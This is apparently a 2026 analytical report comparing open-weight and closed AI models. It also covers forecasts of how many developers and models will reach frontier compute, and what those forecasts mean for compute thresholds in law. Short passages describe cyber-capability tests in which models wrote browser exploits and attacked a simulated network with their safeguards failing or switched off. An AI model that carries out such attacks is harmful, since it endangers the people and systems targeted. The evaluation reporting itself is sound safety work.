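
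K3's weakest result in that collection was in professional knowledge work, where Fable 5 led by 92 points on the Elo scale used in chess. On the usual version of that scale, Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons. When K3's weights came out, Raschka's index put the model 95 days behind, level with a closed model from late April.

A week after the launch, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed a much larger gap in hacking ability. The testers asked K3 to write attacks on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

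K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it can break into a small and poorly defended network by itself. Its safeguards did not block the attempts. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the Chrome test, and the simulated network had no defenders. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance from them.

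K3 was thus close to the frontier in web design but far behind in hacking. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it also lagged in mathematics. Expressing the gap as a single number of months hides this variation. K3 did best in fields where developers can easily produce training tasks and check the answers.

Its successor is just as uneven. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 more reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. These are some of Moonshot's own results, as reported in ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*:

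| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 75.5 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Scientific command-line tasks | 38.1 | 68.1 | 63.3 |
| Writing whole programs (Program Bench) | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Hard expert questions (HLE-Diamond) | 39.4 | 65.8 | 60.9 |

Open models look weaker in real use than in the first two rows. Arena also ranks models by how well they did in more than 17,500 long sessions with users, judged by signs such as complaints and corrections. K3.1 Pro came first among open models but thirteenth overall.

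Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on 1 December. Raschka's index ranks it as the best American open model, but 177 days behind the frontier and about three months behind Moonshot's open model. Ergo scores higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Amazon's own software engineering test, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. As with DeepSeek V4, the developer's own test rates the model higher than outsiders' tests do.

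### Why companies publish weights, and why they stop

Strong open-weight models depend on a few companies, unlike many open-source projects. Thousands of programmers and many companies maintain the Linux operating system, and they could carry on if any one of them left. People who download Kimi K3 can adapt it, but they can't train the next version without Moonshot's data and a large cluster. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Swiss model Apertus comes with its data and training code, but it is far from the frontier, as are the models that volunteers have trained over the internet.

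If Moonshot and its competitors stopped publishing weights, users would keep the ones they already had, but no community could currently train a successor of the same quality.

The companies have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights. Nvidia's Nemotron models create demand for its chips. Amazon rents out computing to run Ergo, and one of its vice presidents said the market lacked an open-weight model from an American company with Amazon's reputation, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). In July, Thinking Machines released an open-weight model that customers can adapt extensively. Publishing weights helps Chinese developers win foreign customers who would not send their data to servers in China.

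Developers can still earn money from a model after publishing its weights. Few customers can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so many pay Moonshot or another host. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and bills more than $20 million a year. Amazon restricts resale of Ergo by companies with revenue above the same level, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026).

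Open-weight models account for a much larger share of use than of revenue. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight, and seven of those came from China. But between May and September 2025, providers of closed models earned 96% of the revenue from models there. As training gets more expensive, developers have more reason to keep the weights of their best models private.

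Meta and Alibaba have both published the weights of large models and later kept newer models closed. Meta published Llama 3.1-405B in 2024 but offered Muse Spark, released in April 2026, only through its own service. Alibaba published its large Qwen3 model in 2025, then kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus closed while continuing to publish smaller models.

In Epoch's data, GPT-5.5 Pro led with an ECI score of 159, Muse Spark scored 155, and the best open model, Kimi K2.6, scored 152. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the gap between open and closed models in late May would have been about four points instead of eight. The lag therefore depends on companies' publishing decisions as well as their ability.

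### Possible restrictions

A developer can't recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards. This matters most for hacking. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on an internal hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. If other developers do the same, open models will fall further behind closed ones at hacking because their developers chose to limit them.

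The American government has been undecided about Chinese open-weight models. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described publishing weights as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. The committee recommended building an American alternative and tracking which models American organisations use. Amazon says some of its customers worry that new rules could block Chinese models or require companies to disclose their use.

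A ban would reduce Chinese developers' American revenue and help Ergo and Nemotron, but it would not stop the Chinese developers from publishing. Rules against releasing dangerous capabilities would affect American open-weight developers too. In August, the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

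### Keeping pace, catching up or leading

Trend lines have been a poor guide to when open models will catch up. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index to zero on that date. Dborin didn't take the result very seriously, because the average lag across 18 of the company's benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Open models had not caught up when 3 December came, as Raschka's 93-day figure shows.

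Mozilla's figures allow a similar calculation. Using METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, but that their task length doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 for closed models. Open models are therefore 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings behind and would catch up in

0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

That would be around August 2027. This forecast is no more reliable than the one for 3 December, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and a small error in either growth rate would move the date by years.

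The gap is more likely to stay fairly steady, because followers can learn from every closed model on sale but still need months to train their own. It could grow if Chinese developers lose the chips they rent abroad or if the leading companies keep more of their best models private. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to trail by up to nine months as export controls and measures against distillation take effect.

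Open models will probably keep leading some individual tests, as Kimi K3 did in web design. They are much less likely to hold a lasting overall lead, partly because a company with the world's best model could charge far more for it by keeping it closed. Nvidia and Amazon are the most likely exceptions, since both could earn the money back by selling chips and computing, but neither has yet trained the best open model or the best model overall.

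## Forecasts of how many developers will remain at the frontier

Forecasts of the number of frontier models can look contradictory because some include every model above a fixed amount of training compute, while others include only models close to the largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives historical figures for both. In its dataset, the number of models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 by the end of 2020 to 54 by the end of 2023. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

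As training runs grow, more models pass a fixed compute threshold each year, and those that passed it earlier still count. A threshold set relative to the largest run rises as that run grows. There could therefore be hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP in 2030, but only about a dozen trained with nearly as much compute as the largest.

### Epoch's forecast

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses six inputs. Three of them give the size of the largest run in each future year:

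largest run = cost of the cluster × computing speed per dollar × length of the run

Epoch assumed that three things would grow each year: the cost about threefold, from $3 billion at the start of 2025; speed per dollar 1.3-fold; and the length of the run by 13%, from 100 days. Together, these would increase training compute about 4.4-fold a year, close to the past trend.

The other three inputs are the number of notable models released each year, the number of those trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute is distributed across all of them. Notable models include those that set records, attract many citations or have many users. To estimate the distribution, Epoch compared the models from 2010 to 2024 with the largest training runs of their time. A few used close to as much compute as the largest runs, and most used far less.

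Epoch then adjusted the top of this distribution so that it contained the assumed number of models near the largest run. For each year, it randomly drew as many models as it expected developers to release and counted those above each threshold. If the largest run used 10^28 FLOP, for example, a model with 2% of that would have used 2×10^26 FLOP, so it would count as above 10^26 but not as near the frontier. Epoch counted only new training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and the R1 model built on it count as one.

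Epoch ran the calculation for three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

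The median scenario continues past trends. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they were already building and then stop increasing their investment. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. The aggressive scenario's figures deserve little weight because it would need about 700 GW for training alone in 2030, while Epoch expected all the world's AI to have around 100 GW that year.

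Epoch assumed that 11 models would be near the largest training run in 2030. It got this number by extending 11% annual growth since 2010, a trend it called weak. The conservative figure of 3 is the historical median.

Epoch tested a simplified version of the method by using earlier data to predict the number of new models in 2024. Across four compute thresholds, the predictions were off by an average of 5 models using data up to 2022 and 8.5 using data up to 2019. Taking the distribution of compute from an unusual year could also change the forecast by a factor of two.

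### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning used the same database but started from the total computing available for AI. Training compute had grown 6.3-fold a year in the database, while a forecast for the AI 2027 project implied 3.4-fold growth in all AI computing. They gave the lower figure three times the weight:

(3 × 3.4 + 6.3) ÷ 4 ≈ 4.1 times a year

They assumed that developers would use 40% of this computing to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In past years, the models in each tenfold size range had together used about ten times as much compute as those in the range below, so around 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. In 2023 the largest was Google's Gemini Ultra at 5×10^25 FLOP, and models within a factor of ten of it used 1.22×10^26 of the year's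 1.35×10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning also needed to estimate the largest model's share of each year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train a model of that size, and if it is 5%, at most twenty can. Kumar and Manning used a range of 5% to 50%, centred on about 16%, because they expected more developers to reach the frontier. They named xAI, Inflection and Mistral as examples of newcomers, but only xAI had a model in Epoch's mid-2025 list that used at least a tenth of the record training compute.

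These are their median forecasts, with 90% ranges:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all models by the end of the year | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all models by the end of the year | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The forecast was for around 7 models a year within half an order of magnitude of the largest training run (a factor of about three), and 21 or 22 within one and a half orders (a factor of about 30).

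A simplified version of their calculation explains why these counts hardly change:

models within a factor of ten ≈ 0.9 ÷ (largest model's share × average size relative to the largest)

If the models in this group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average size is 39% of the largest. With a share of 16%, the formula gives 0.9 ÷ (0.16 × 0.39) ≈ 14 models. Total computing is not in the formula, so its growth does not change the count. The count stays steady because the largest model's share is assumed to stay in the same range. If the share rose to 30%, the count would fall to about 8.

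### The forecasts and the models of 2026

Forecasts of how many models would reach 10^26 FLOP of training compute look too high. Epoch AI expected about 30 by the start of 2027, and Kumar and Manning expected 24 by the end of 2026. Epoch has documented three: Grok-3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. It marks its estimates for the last two as speculative.

The true number is higher, but developers no longer publish training compute figures. Epoch AI's mid-2026 table gives 9.7×10^24 FLOP for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro but no figure for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable probably did too.

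The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained with roughly 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute, or 2×10^26 to 5×10^26 FLOP. That seems too high for Opus 4.5. Vladimir Nesov now assumes that the Opus 4 models were trained on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, which would perform only about 6×10^25 FLOP in three months at 30% utilisation.

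Counting a handful of other undisclosed runs, the total is perhaps ten, as in Epoch's conservative scenario, although investment did not stall as it does in that scenario. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents (H100e) to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate would give about 50 million at the end of 2026, roughly what Epoch's chip sales figures imply.

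Developers had enough chips for larger training runs but used them for other things. Kumar and Manning assumed that 40% of AI computing would go into training released models, but at OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of R&D compute, or between 5% and 10% of all the company's computing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months in 2025, and that this would have been "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI trained GPT-5 with an estimated 6.6×10^25 FLOP.

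The forecast for 10^25 FLOP has been more accurate. Epoch listed 33 models in mid-2025 and another 22 possible ones, which is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 45 for the end of that year.

Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast that 15 models would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2026, because the count depends on the size of that run, which outsiders can only estimate. A model the size of GPT-5 would count if the largest run is still Grok 4's, at 5×10^26 FLOP, but not if Astra used 1.2×10^27 FLOP, the top of the range of estimates.

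### From models to developers

Neither paper forecasts the number of developers, so the conversion from models to developers here is rough arithmetic. Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. The ratio is lower near the top. Six models with a published estimate were within a factor of ten of Grok-3, and they came from five developers, with Anthropic responsible for two of the models.

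At two models per developer, a rate between the two observed ratios, Epoch's 11 models near the largest run in 2030 would come from five or six developers. The observed ratios would give four and nine developers. Also at two models per developer, Kumar and Manning's 15 models would mean seven or eight developers in 2028, and Epoch's conservative scenario would mean one or two.

These figures count developers by compute, not by how good their models are.

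### A forecast about companies

In June 2025, a contributor to an internet forum used costs to predict which companies could get enough compute for frontier training in 2026. A frontier training system had cost $5–7 billion in 2024, when it consisted of 100,000 H100s, and $7–11 billion in 2025. In 2026 it would need 400,000 Blackwell chips and a gigawatt of power, and would cost $35–45 billion. Since such a site takes about a year to build, a company without the money in 2025 would be too late. To the contributor, Google and OpenAI seemed certain to have enough compute, and Anthropic, Meta and xAI might. No other company that wanted to build the most advanced AI was in contention.

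The list of companies remains accurate. Epoch AI estimated the compute of the same five developers for the end of 2025, although it did not estimate how much Microsoft and Amazon give their own researchers. According to Epoch AI's data, every site that has held the record for largest AI data centre since August 2024 was built for one of these five. The doubts about Anthropic and xAI proved unnecessary, as the two largest sites in late November 2026 were xAI's Colossus 2 and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle.

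The forecast was also right about the size of the largest sites. In November, OpenAI's Abilene site had the equivalent of about a million H100s, or about 400,000 Blackwell chips. But OpenAI trained Astra on only 100,000, and Anthropic advanced the frontier with runs that needed less than half the computing power of Astra's cluster. The forecast was more accurate about who would have the most compute than about how much compute a frontier model would need.

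### How long the leaders can outgrow the rest

OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing faster than the industry as a whole, which cannot continue indefinitely. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* illustrates this with two companies that start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple their own capacity every year while the total triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

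The leading developers' share of total compute doubles in about two and a half years and exceeds 80% after five. After that, their compute can grow only slightly faster than the total. To keep quadrupling compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital expenditure every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Progress could continue even if spending stayed level, because the industry would still add chips each year and the chips would improve.

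The date depends heavily on the growth rates. The capacity sold each quarter is now growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and total capacity is growing at roughly the same rate. If the two companies still quadrupled their capacity each year, they would reach 80% in three years instead of five. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in OpenAI's computing spending at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold. If their combined capacity only tripled each year, they would need more than seven years.

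The two companies would also need the consent of the chips' owners. Google holds a quarter of the world's AI computing, so they could not reach 80% unless Google rented them some of the chips it now uses itself. The 80% figure is therefore better read as a limit on how long their present growth can last than as a prediction of their market share.

Even if two companies each had 40% of the computing, there would be room for a few others. A rival would need 4% to have a tenth as much as either, so the remaining 20% could support at most five such rivals, for a total of seven companies. There would be fewer if some of that 20% went to recommendation systems, scientific models or small developers. But a smaller company could devote a larger share of its computing to one large run.

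### What would change the number

The number of developers near the frontier would increase most if the largest training runs grew more slowly. Mistral's plans imply that it will have about 157,000 H100e by the end of 2027. If it used all of them for three months at 30% utilisation, it could perform 3.7×10^26 FLOP. If the largest run is then still around 10^27 FLOP, Mistral would be well within a factor of ten of it. If the largest run instead grows fivefold a year from 5.8×10^26 FLOP, the central calculation for Astra, it will reach about 4.3×10^27 FLOP and Mistral will be just outside that range.

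Other changes could help newcomers. If chips became plentiful, owners would have to accept shorter contracts and smaller deposits. A Chinese breakthrough in memory production would give several capable developers the chips they lack. Microsoft or Amazon could join the leaders by keeping more of the computing they now rent out.

Concentrated ownership of computing favors fewer leading developers. The five largest American cloud companies own a growing share of the world's AI computing, so a newcomer increasingly has to rent from a competitor or a competitor's investor. If OpenAI ran out of money, a larger company might buy it, and the number of leading developers would fall even if every chip stayed in use. SpaceX has shown that a company can step back from the frontier because renting out its chips pays better.

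Better algorithms let more developers build a model as good as today's best, but they may also make a very large training run more valuable to the few companies that can afford one. The number of developers with models near the frontier in capability could then rise, while the number with training runs close to the largest in size falls.

### What this means for compute thresholds in law

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts are that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will exceed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. At 2.75 models per developer, 165 models would come from about 60 developers, ten times as many as are likely to train a model with close to as much compute as the largest run.

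The law will cover a different number of models. The EU doesn't regulate a model that its developer offers only in China, but a company that modifies someone else's model may take on legal duties. Epoch AI notes that EU guidelines treat a modified model as new if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K3, a third is about 8×10^24 FLOP, which 3,400 H100s could perform in three months. Many more companies could afford that than could train Kimi K3 from scratch.

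So far, the threshold of 10^26 has covered too few models, because most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below it. Lowering it to 10^25, as Anthropic has proposed, would cover those models but also many weaker ones. Kumar and Manning suggest that regulators could hire more staff and set fewer requirements for less risky models, or exclude some models. The EU's AI Office can also change its threshold.

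A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steadier number of models, about 15 a year by their forecast. But regulators would have to know how large the largest run was. Based on public estimates for Grok 4 and Astra, today's cutoff could be anywhere from 5×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 FLOP, so the law might or might not cover a model the size of GPT-5. Each new record would also raise the cutoff and release smaller models from regulation, whether or not they had become safer. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2028 will produce a model as capable as one that takes 9×10^26 today, but the run could by then be too small for the law to cover.
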